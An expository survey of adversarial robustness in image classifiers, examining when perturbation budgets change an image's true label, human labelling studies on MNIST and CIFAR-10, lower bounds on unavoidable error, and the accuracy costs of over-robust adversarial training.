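At r = 0.5, a boundary halfway between the points passes at both points. At 0.75, the regions around them overlap, so no classifier can pass at both. An accurate classifier can still pass at one of them if its boundary is close to the other, which gives it the same robust error as the classifier that always answers "cat".

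At 1.01, each point lies inside the other's region. An accurate classifier fails on all the data, while one that always predicts "cat" fails only on the dogs. The most robust classifiers therefore give both points the same label, so they disagree with the most accurate classifier on half the data. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) contains a very similar example.

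Chowdhury and Urner use the margin rate, Φ(r), to measure how large a fixed radius the data allows. Φ(r) is the share of the data within distance r of an input that the best classifier labels differently. When the boundary is halfway between the two points, Φ(r) is 0 up to r = 0.5 and 1 for larger r.

Most data change more gradually. If inputs are spread evenly along a line 10 units long and the label switches in the middle, the margin rate is Φ(r) = r/5, or 2% at a radius of 0.1. The most accurate classifier then provably has a robust error within two percentage points of the lowest possible. Any classifier with the lowest robust error has an ordinary error within two points of the lowest possible. If each input has only one possible label, the two classifiers disagree on at most 2% of the data.

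The last guarantee fails when labels are uncertain. Suppose the label is "cat" with probability 51% on the left half of the line and 49% on the right, and "dog" otherwise. The most accurate classifier still switches from "cat" to "dog" in the middle and is wrong 49% of the time. With r = 0.25, the 5% of inputs nearest the boundary count as errors whatever their label, which raises its robust error to about 51.6%. A classifier that always answers "cat" has a robust error of 50%. The most accurate and most robust classifiers again disagree on half the data, although their ordinary errors differ by one percentage point. Chowdhury and Urner construct a similar case in two dimensions.

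Even a safe fixed radius can be too small for some points. Their next example has two pairs of points, each with one point from each class. The left pair is 0.2 apart and the right pair is 1.1 apart. A fixed radius above 0.1 would cause failures on the left. But at 0.1, a classifier can pass even if its boundary is only 0.1 from a point on the right, where there is room for 0.55. The adaptive rule requires 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

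Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, made the same case independently. Their region around x contains every input that is closer to x than to any data with a different label, so it need not be a ball and can extend a long way in directions where there are no such data. They prove that one classifier keeps the same label throughout each region without losing any accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions around every input. A vote among the k nearest training examples approaches this ideal as the number of examples n grows, provided that k grows faster than log n.

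*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also lets the shape of the region vary. It replaces the ball with an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions in which nearby data vary most. In X-rays, for example, moving in one such direction might make a lesion slightly larger or smaller.

Nobody knows the best possible classifier for photographs, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius as half the distance from x to the nearest training example with a different label. Regions of this size never overlap if their labels differ. Chowdhury and Urner also consider adding randomly perturbed copies of the training examples, drawn from within these regions. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier's error still falls towards zero as the data grow, provided each input has only one possible label.

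On MNIST, however, this estimate is too large by human standards. Yang and colleagues measured L∞ distances from test digits to training digits of other classes, and half the smallest distance is 0.406. Yet the hand-made changes of at most 0.4 had altered most people's reading of most of the digits. The nearest real 5 to a given 3 is further away than the nearest image that people would call a 5, because a collection of ordinary handwriting is unlikely to include a 3 carefully edited into a 5.

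### The data distribution as judge

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) also uses the data distribution, but to define an adversarial example instead of a radius. A perturbed input x′ is adversarial if the original label y is still the most probable label for x′ under that distribution, but the classifier gives x′ a different label.

In the two-point example, an attacker who moves the cat point by one unit puts it exactly on the dog point, where the label is certain to be "dog". A classifier that predicts "dog" there is correct, so this perturbation doesn't count as an adversarial example. Stutz and colleagues use almost the same pair of points to explain their definition.

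Stutz and colleagues then apply this definition to an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that, for some data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers, and the label is +1 or −1. The first number equals the label 90% of the time. The second follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 3 for the label +1 and on −3 for the label −1. The attacker subtracts 6 from the second number of a +1 input, which moves a typical value from 3 to −3. Even if the first number is still +1, the label −1 is now about seven million times as likely as +1. The attack has changed the correct label, so under this definition it doesn't show that accuracy and robustness conflict. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

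*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) defines the true label as the one given by any chosen reference classifier, including human vision. As in Petersen and Zech's definition, an adversarial perturbation must turn a correct prediction into a wrong one without changing the true label. The paper proves that accuracy and robustness never conflict if the reference is the best possible classifier. In that case the reference has the lowest possible ordinary error, and it has no adversarial errors because it never disagrees with itself.

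If the test instead counts the original label as correct for every change within the budget, this result also requires that the best classifier's prediction stay the same under those changes for practically all the data. Suggala and colleagues illustrate this with two squares of data separated by a gap of 2, where the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time. Training against changes of up to 1 per coordinate left the ordinary error at 30%, but larger budgets could raise it.

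Their definition considers only perturbations that leave the reference's label unchanged, so it does not penalize over-robust mistakes, such as still predicting "3" for the altered 5. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* proposes a stricter ideal, in which the prediction changes when the true label does.

A more serious weakness of using the data distribution to judge mistakes is that it can't settle cases where the image never occurs in the data. Stutz and colleagues restrict their definition to inputs with non-zero probability, which excludes the ordinary adversarial examples in their own experiments. They made a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, slanted, resized and rotated in known ways, so for any perturbed letter they could search for the closest image that this process could have produced. For ordinary adversarial examples, that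 image was almost always the original letter, so nearly the whole perturbation pointed away from the possible images. These perturbed letters had zero probability, so the definition doesn't cover them. It does cover letters that an attacker shifts, slants, resizes or rotates in the permitted ways, and mistakes on those are ordinary test errors found by deliberate search.

Chowdhury and Urner fill this gap by giving each unnatural image the label of the nearest region of real data, as do Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri. But which region is nearest depends on the chosen norm, so misalignment returns. The altered digit may still be closer to real 3s than to real 5s, even though people read it as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this problem by using human labels, since people can agree on the label of an image that would never occur in the data.

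### Disagreement among people

Testing takes more work when people are the judge. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the original label because perturbed images usually don't come with labels of their own. Newer work often does the same. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, call the quantitative definition of robustness an open problem, but their own definition compares predictions with the original label. The definition in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of medical scans, does include a human judge, requiring that a perturbation leave a human observer's reading of the scan unchanged.

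People also disagree about labels. Tramèr and colleagues recruited 40 people to label digits. For 98 of 100 unaltered digits, everyone who saw the digit gave it the same label, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. People disagreed more about the altered digits, and for some of these no label reached the 70% agreement that the researchers required. The choice of threshold affects ε*(x). If 65% of people read an altered 3 as a 5, the label has changed under a 60% rule, but the image is unlabelable under a 70% rule. When the researchers compared people with networks, they used the most common answer instead of the 70% threshold.

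The answers can also depend on viewing conditions. Diochnos and colleagues discuss images designed to fool people who have limited time to look, for which "I do not know" would be a plausible answer. The judge can record that answer using the unlabelable category.

A panel may also agree on a label that isn't the most probable one. Suggala and colleagues show that accuracy and robustness can then conflict even under their definition. Training for accuracy favours the most probable labels, while training for robustness favours the panel's, so the network's predictions depend on the weight given to each goal.

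### When the purpose sets another standard

Sometimes the original label is the right standard even after the image has changed. Diochnos and colleagues explain that the corrupted-instance definition suits tasks in which the classifier receives a damaged input and has to recover the label of the undamaged one. Suppose someone edits a tumour out of a patient's scan so well that every radiologist calls the new image healthy. That label describes the image correctly, but it is the wrong diagnosis because the patient still has the tumour. A network given only the edited scan may be unable to make the right diagnosis, because a healthy patient's scan could look exactly the same.

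A changed label can also be harmless, depending on what the system is for. *SeFaR* (2026) tests networks against functional requirements, which state that if the input meets one condition, the output must meet another. For a driving system, a requirement might be that it never reports a clear road when a person is in the lane. A perturbation that changes the prediction from "pedestrian" to "clear road" would make the system violate this requirement, but one that changes it to "cyclist" would not, even though the label is wrong.

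## At what size does a perturbation stop being a fair test?

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is far below the sizes at which every classifier must make errors, but it is large enough to change what some photographs show. In one small study, people could no longer reliably identify the labelled object in about 7% of the test images after an attack on a highly robust network. Misclassifying those images may not be the network's fault.

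### Grey images and colliding pairs

An L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same grey square, which caps robust accuracy at 10% when ten classes are equally common. With unequal classes, the cap is the largest class's share of the pictures.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use this limit to check attacks. If a defence scores better than random guessing against perturbations of size 0.5, the attack has missed perturbations that certainly exist. They also observe that noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, but people can often read MNIST digits under noise of size 0.3.

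A smaller budget can still erase part of a picture. If each colour channel varies by at most 2ε across a patch, the attacker can set every pixel to the midpoint, and whatever the patch showed disappears. At ε = 8/255, this works for differences of up to 16/255, or about 6% of the full range. The attacker can also draw a new pattern with that much contrast on a plain patch of sky or fur. Most objects contrast more than this with their background, but a dark cat on a dark sofa may not.

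The distance between images of different classes sets another limit. If a cat photograph and a dog photograph are at most 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so no classifier can be robust on both.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) lists the smallest distance between images of different classes in each of several datasets, leaving out duplicates and corrupted images. Half of that distance is the smallest perturbation size at which two images of different classes can be perturbed into the same image.

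| Dataset | Images | First collision, L∞ | First collision, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10,000 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.135 | 1.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 0.135 | 2.6 |
| GTS (traffic signs) | 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.45 |

For CIFAR-10, the first collision occurs at more than four times the usual L∞ budget. In the full training set that Yang and colleagues measured, it occurs lower, at 0.106, since a larger collection tends to contain a closer pair. For the traffic signs, the first L∞ collision occurs much lower still, barely above 8/255, and the standard CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5 would be too large for at least one pair of signs.

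### How many errors are unavoidable?

One colliding pair forces a classifier to misclassify only one image, so a budget just above these figures is still almost fair. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to count the unavoidable errors when there are two classes.

If we draw a line between every cat and dog image that are within 2ε of each other, a classifier must fail on at least one image in each connected pair. The minimum number of failures is the size of the largest set of lines in which no image appears twice. Counting every line would overstate the failures, because one cat may be connected to fifty dogs, and the classifier can resolve all fifty conflicts by failing on that cat alone. If each class has 2,000 images and the largest set has 200 lines, the classifier must fail on at least 200 of the 4,000 images,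 an error rate of at least 5%.

No classifier can do better than that, and some classifier achieves it. The König–Egerváry theorem, a result about matchings, guarantees that some set of 200 images includes at least one end of every line. No collisions remain among the other images, so a classifier that fails on those 200 can protect all the rest.

Bhagoji and colleagues state the result in terms of optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the lowest average penalty. Here, the penalty for pairing a cat with a dog is 0 if they collide and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest average penalty for pairing all the cats with all the dogs, the lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2. In the example, 200 of the 2,000 pairs have no penalty, so C is 0.9 and the error is again 5%. This version also covers continuous distributions, where there are no individual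 images to count.

They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. Under the L∞ norm, the lowest possible error stays at zero until the maximum perturbation exceeds 0.2, which is more than six times 8/255. The error reaches 50% at 0.5, because every image can then be turned the same grey and a classifier can only guess between the two equally sized classes.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding et al., 2023) extends the calculation to more than two classes, where counting pairs is no longer enough. Suppose a cat, a dog and a frog image are equally common and each pair collides. If a single image lies within ε of all three, the attacker can always submit that image, and no classifier can be right more than a third of the time. If there are only three halfway images, one for each pair, a classifier can toss a coin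 between the two possible labels at each of them and be right half the time.

Their general method assigns each training image a probability of surviving the attack and maximises the average. The only constraint is that when images of different classes all lie within ε of a common point, their probabilities must sum to at most 1. With ten classes, this linear program is too large to solve exactly, but Dai and colleagues found upper and lower bounds on the maximum that are nearly equal at ordinary values of ε.

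For the CIFAR-10 training set, the lowest possible error is 0 at L2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, but the best models with proven robustness had error rates of 60% and 80% at those budgets. At a budget of 3, six times the usual one, the calculation found about 3 million colliding groups of three images and 10 million groups of four, but including them didn't raise the lower bound on error. On a smaller task with 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships, ordinary adversarial training couldn't reduce the error much below 60% at a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero.

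These comparisons show that the perturbation budget doesn't make errors unavoidable on the collected images, but they are weaker evidence about new ones. Bhagoji and colleagues also solve a case in which the whole distribution is known, which shows how large the difference between collected and new examples can be. The two classes are clouds centred at μ and −μ, with independent noise of size 1 in every coordinate. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can move each coordinate of both centres towards zero by up to ε. The lowest possible error depends only on the length of what remains of μ.

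Suppose that one coordinate of μ is 2 and 400 others are 0.1. The length of μ is 2.83, and the best classifier is wrong on 0.23% of unaltered inputs. A budget of 0.1 reduces the 400 weak coordinates to zero and the strong one to 1.9, which raises the lowest possible error to 2.9%. But in a sample of 2,000 inputs from each class, practically no two from different classes would be within 0.2 of each other, so counting collisions would give a lowest possible error of zero. The estimate of zero for CIFAR-10 could be too low for the same reason.

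### People's answers on the images that beat a robust network

None of these limits depends on what a perturbed image looks like. To study appearance directly, Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on their best CIFAR-10 network, which under attack classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly and failed on the other 2,629. Three members of the research team then labelled those 2,629 perturbed images at their own pace over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. Afterwards they did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, served as a fourth rater for the perturbed images.

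The three people gave the stored label for about 64% of the perturbed images on average, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Each person did at least 21% worse on these images than on the unaltered versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues count a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its stored label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The rule is meant to discount lucky guesses. If four raters guess independently at random among ten classes, there is a 34% chance that at least one is right, so accepting a single correct answer would pass about a third of unreadable images. The chance that two or more are right is only 5%. People rarely guess that blindly, though. If all four can see that the picture shows an animal and guess among the same three classes, the chance that at least two pick the stored label is 41%, so the rule could pass a fair number of unclear images as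 valid.

By this rule, 1,902 of the images were valid and 727 were not. Some of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object.

| Perturbed image | Number | Share of the network's failures | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 72% | 19.0% |
| Deceptive | about 284 | 11% | 2.8% |
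| Ambiguous | about 443 | 17% | 4.4% |

On this count, the test is responsible for about 28% of the failures and the network for 72%. When the network "fails" on a deceptive image, it gives the answer that most of the people gave. Removing all 727 invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the network classified 7,371 (79.49%) correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate how well people would do on the whole test. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 perturbed images that the network got right, and they add the average person's correct answers on the other 2,629. This gives an accuracy of 90.46%, so a network as good as the raters would still appear to fail on almost a tenth of the standard test. On the valid images alone, the same calculation gives 96.46%.

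The 73.71% was a record in 2024, and progress since has been slow. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28%. If attacks on that model made the same number of images invalid, it would score about 81% on the valid ones, so most of its errors would still be the model's fault.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar ceiling without human participants. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. One term of the formula shrinks as the network grows, another shrinks as the training set grows, and a third stays constant however large either gets. With perfect synthetic images, the constant is 0.48, which they convert to an accuracy of about 90%.

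The agreement with the human figure is suggestive, but the estimate extrapolates a long way from networks that score below 75%. It also depends on the formula: another one fitted by the same researchers has a constant of 0.52, which converts to 87% in the same way. They estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

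### How firm is the 28%?

The panel had only three people, all from the team that ran the attack. A larger panel could raise or lower the figure.

Some of the 727 images may have been hard to read even before they were altered. If people were right on 64% of the perturbed images and did 25% worse than on the originals, their accuracy on the originals was about 85% if the 25% is a relative drop, or 89% if it is in percentage points. Either way, they disagreed with the stored label on more than a tenth of the unaltered images. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%, so about 632 of its 2,629 failures needed no perturbation. When the original image is unclear, the stored label is a poor standard, and a smaller perturbation budget wouldn't change that.

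A different weakness makes 727 look too low. AutoAttack searches for perturbations that fool the network, not ones that confuse people, so some other perturbation within 8/255 might have made a valid image unreadable. The raters also never saw the 7,371 images on which the attack failed, and some of those may have a label-changing distance below 8/255. The study therefore counts only the images that one attack on one network spoiled, which may be fewer than an attacker could spoil within the budget.

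The choice of network matters because perturbations aimed at robust networks seem to affect people more. Bartoldson and colleagues contrast two earlier experiments. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that images made by attacking ordinary networks misled people who saw them only briefly, but generally not people who had enough time to look. In 2023, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that small L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs could mislead people, and did so more effectively when the attacked network had first been made robust. Extra viewing time may not help with such images. Veerabadran and colleagues also reported in 2023 that adversarial perturbations can influence people's judgements of images with higher resolution than CIFAR-10's.

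If the same holds for CIFAR-10, the share of failures that are unfair will grow as networks improve, because better training can remove failures on valid images but can't make a spoiled image readable. With 727 invalid images, a network with 85% robust accuracy would have 1,500 failures, and almost half of them would be on invalid images.

### Noticing a change and seeing another object

People often notice that someone has altered an image and still recognise what it shows. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested only whether people notice the change. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds, along with copies of each photograph perturbed by 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The perturbations came from attacks on one of two networks. Participants had to decide whether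 each of the 50 images was perturbed.

Participants almost always missed changes of 1/255. At 4/255 a majority noticed, and at 8/255 more than 80% did. Four of every five images were perturbed, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would have scored 80% overall, but the near-total failure at 1/255 shows that participants weren't doing this. They had seen examples of perturbed images beforehand, so people who aren't expecting an attack would probably notice less.

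Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful. Whether people notice an attack matters if the attacker has to get past a human operator, but it doesn't determine whether the network made a mistake. Nobody in this study had to name a bird's species, and a bird with a strange texture over its feathers is still a bird. A network that misclassifies it is wrong even if everyone can see the texture.

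The photographs were also much larger than CIFAR-10's, at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 12.2, compared with 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image. The same L∞ budget can therefore be easier or harder to see depending on the resolution, so we can't assume that the detection rates for birds apply to CIFAR-10.

At the other extreme, people can still recognise images after obvious changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered photographs with coloured geometric patterns and set no limit on the size of the change. Six people sorted the results into ten classes without time pressure, with 25 images at each of four levels of opacity. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level. Five models were tested on the same task. One had been trained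 on a similar pattern and was much more accurate than before that training, but the accuracy of the others often fell sharply at the faintest visible level.

The pattern's opacity was 128 at the hardest level. If the opacity scale runs to 255, as it usually does, the pattern could shift a colour value by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. People still named almost all the objects, even though an attacker with roughly that L∞ budget can turn every image grey. The pattern covers the photograph but doesn't remove the differences in brightness and colour that make the object visible, whereas a uniform grey removes all of them.

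A budget of 0.5 is unfair as a worst-case test because it includes the grey square. But a model that fails on a masked photograph within that budget has still made a mistake.

### Images built to divide robust networks

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that networks are closer to human performance than the standard scores imply, but their study used only images within 8/255 of a photograph. The deceptive CIFAR-10 images are therefore limited evidence that robust networks see much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared people with robust networks on images with no norm budget.

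The experiment used four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42% to 62%. For each pair, the goal was to find images that the two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car. The images came from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, and the search adjusted BigGAN's inputs instead of individual pixels. This kept object-like forms in the images, though many didn't look natural. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it.

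The result was 1,008 images, covering all six pairs of classifiers and every pairing of eight classes. Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, with ten people judging each one. For each image, they chose between the two classes that the classifiers had been steered towards and said how sure they were, with no time limit.

Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, on images built to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other nine people matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better when people were certain of their answers. When all ten people agreed on an image, the classifiers matched their answer only 45% to 55% of the time.

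Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always chose opposite classes, so each person's choice on an image matched exactly one of them, and the average across the four classifiers had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. Reznik and colleagues checked that the design could show such a difference by simulating choices that followed one classifier's preferences. That classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices.

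The tests of classifiers that weren't used to make the images are more informative, because the design didn't hold their scores near 50%. When the four classifiers judged images built to divide the others, they matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench averaged 67.3% across all the images, and the best reached 73.2%. Two people who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. So the classifiers' judgements partly match people's, but each classifier differs from people more than people differ from one another. Each classifier scored lower on images aimed at it, which suggests that it also has its own peculiarities that images made for a different classifier may not reveal.

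Reznik and colleagues point out that these disagreements are not failures of robustness at 4/255. Adversarial training directly constrains the network only on images within the budget around each training photograph, and these pictures can lie outside it. The results also don't show whether 4/255 is a fair budget, because nobody started from a photograph with a known label and measured how much it had changed.

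Reznik and colleagues' results show that a robustness score poorly predicts how a network will classify images outside the perturbation budget. Among the 17 additional classifiers, they found no significant link between accuracy under a strong attack and agreement with people.

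## What goes wrong when a network is made to resist perturbations that are too large?

Adversarial training with too large a perturbation budget teaches a network to give wrong answers. The network learns to give every perturbed image its original label, so if the budget is large enough to turn an image of a 3 into an image of a 5, the network may learn to call that 5 a 3. A standard test at the same budget counts this wrong answer as correct, because it also uses the original labels.

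*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* gives a simple example of an over-robust classifier. Suppose a program turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before a network classifies the digit. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changing them by up to 0.4 rarely affects the network's input, and the classifier is robust without any special training. But an attacker with the same 0.4 limit can fade the stroke of a 1 to a brightness of 0.6 and draw the rest of a 4 around it at 0.4. People see a 4 in two shades of grey. The program deletes the fainter strokes, so the network still classifies the image as a 1.

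The idea that a network can fail by not reacting to a change in its input goes back to Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an ImageNet classifier that can be run backwards. It turns a photograph into a list of as many numbers as the photograph has pixel values, and uses only 1,000 of them as class scores. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. They also used a gradient search to produce the same failure in a standard network.

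Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this failure to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. They set no limit on how much the input could change. Tramèr and colleagues then looked for the same failure with changes no larger than those that defences are meant to withstand.

### The MNIST experiment

The researchers used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could resist large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program took training digits from other classes and rotated, shifted, slanted and resized them slightly. It picked a version close to the test digit and moved each pixel of the test digit towards it, by no more than the L∞ budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Another automated attack instead limited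 how many pixels could change, and in its successful examples it changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Alteration | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
| L∞ budget 0.3, automated | 21% |
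| L∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ budget 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The difference between 37% and 88% shows how much the program missed. Even 88% may be too low, since a more skilful editor might have changed some of the remaining digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the altered digits for which people's most common answer had changed. The table compares these results with the networks' standard robust accuracy, which is measured against the original labels. Binary-ABS is a published defence that converts its inputs to black and white.

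| Network | Agrees with people, 0.3 | Agrees with people, 0.4 | Standard robust accuracy, 0.3 | Standard robust accuracy, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 92% | 7% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 77% | 60% |

All three agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. The paper cautions that the network that scored 16% was designed for budgets up to 0.3, so its mistakes at 0.4 shouldn't count as a successful attack on the defence. That caution doesn't apply to the 0% at 0.3, but this figure is based on only 21 digits, the ones out of 100 automated alterations at that budget that passed the 70% rule. Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter the network's prediction too.

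The undefended network also misclassified about half of the altered digits at 0.4 and two-thirds at 0.3, so adversarial training worsened an existing weakness.

Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often a network agreed with people on the altered digits, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with them less often than the undefended one did. Ordinary robustness largely stops at the training budget, as the fall from 92% to 7% shows, but over-robustness extends beyond it. A network trained at 0.2 made more mistakes than the undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Keeping the training budget below the label-changing distance therefore doesn't fully prevent these mistakes.

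Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same effect when they tested a network on 100 digits that Tramèr's team had altered by hand. The network's agreement with people fell from 80.0% to 57.9% after adversarial training with perturbations of size up to 0.3.

### A valid certificate that misleads

Some defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test digits, the network provably gives the original label to every image within the budget.

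Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 digits that their program had altered at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand.

The certificate correctly proves that the network's prediction stays the same for every input within the perturbation budget. If the true label changes within that budget, the network must therefore misclassify at least one of those inputs.

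The certificate covers 87% of the test digits, and the handmade alterations changed people's answers for 88% of a random sample. If the 88% holds for the whole test set, both apply to at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of the digits. For each of those, there is an image within the budget that the network provably gets wrong, so its robust accuracy by human labels is then at most 25%.

In the standard test with perturbations up to this size, even a perfect classifier would score at most about 12%, because it would change its answer whenever people changed theirs.

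### Why over-robust networks score well

A network can ignore real changes to a digit and still do well on ordinary digits, because MNIST contains no examples that it would get wrong as a result. According to Yang and colleagues' measurements, a network can keep its answer for each training digit unchanged up to an L∞ distance of 0.36 without having to give any image two labels. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite supply of MNIST's centred, straightened digits might include none of their altered digits.

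To do well on new digits, an over-robust network also needs features that predict the label and survive large perturbations. One such feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well and withstands changes of 0.4, but having many bright pixels doesn't make a digit an 8.

Tramèr and colleagues reproduce the problem in a small model. The true class z is +1 or −1, and each input contains these numbers:

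- x₁ is z/2, and its sign defines the true label.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.
- d further numbers each have an average of z/√d and a variance of k.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless for predicting the class. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual inputs. The model represents this by lowering k to just above 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time.

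We can compare a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ with one that uses only the sign of x₂. The full model also includes occasional labelling errors, which the table leaves out.

| Test on the cleaned data | Sign of x₁ | Sign of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 100% | 95.5% |
| Budget 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Budget 0.99, original labels | 0% | 95.5% |
| Budget 0.99, true labels | 100% | 0% |

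If perturbations can be as large as 0.99, an attacker can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the true class, but can only move x₂ from 1 to 0.01, which doesn't change its sign. Adversarial training with perturbations this large would therefore push the network to rely on x₂ and ignore x₁, even though x₁ alone determines the class.

A classifier that relies on the d remaining numbers fails in the opposite way, by being too sensitive. With d = 3,072, each number has an average of only ±0.018, so shifting them all by 0.036 can give them the other class's average. The paper argues that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data relies on them, but that doesn't follow from the model as defined, because x₁ alone already predicts the class as well as possible. The argument works better in a variant mentioned in a footnote, where x₁ is hard to learn.

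If we know that x₂ and the other d numbers shouldn't matter, we can randomise them during training so that the network can rely only on x₁. The equivalent for MNIST is to rotate and shift the digits before perturbing them. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### The cost on photographs

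CIFAR-10 networks aren't robust enough at large budgets to repeat the MNIST experiment. Some researchers have still tried to train them against perturbations of 32/255, which can turn an image of one class into an image of another. Much smaller perturbations can already make training images unclear. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph that the ordinary ten-step training attack turned into something between a dog and a horse, and they suggest removing such images during training.

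In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues measured the effect of doubling the maximum perturbation size used in training on CIFAR-10. The table shows three of the training methods they tested. The first is the standard method of Mądry and colleagues. The second, TRADES, balances accuracy on unaltered images against the stability of predictions. The third, AWP, perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

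| Method and training budget | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| Standard, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP, 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |

Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 16 percentage points. With TRADES and AWP, it even lowered robust accuracy at 16/255, the size the training was meant to handle. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss to conflicting labels. For example, one of their frog images looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255, but its label in training is still "frog".

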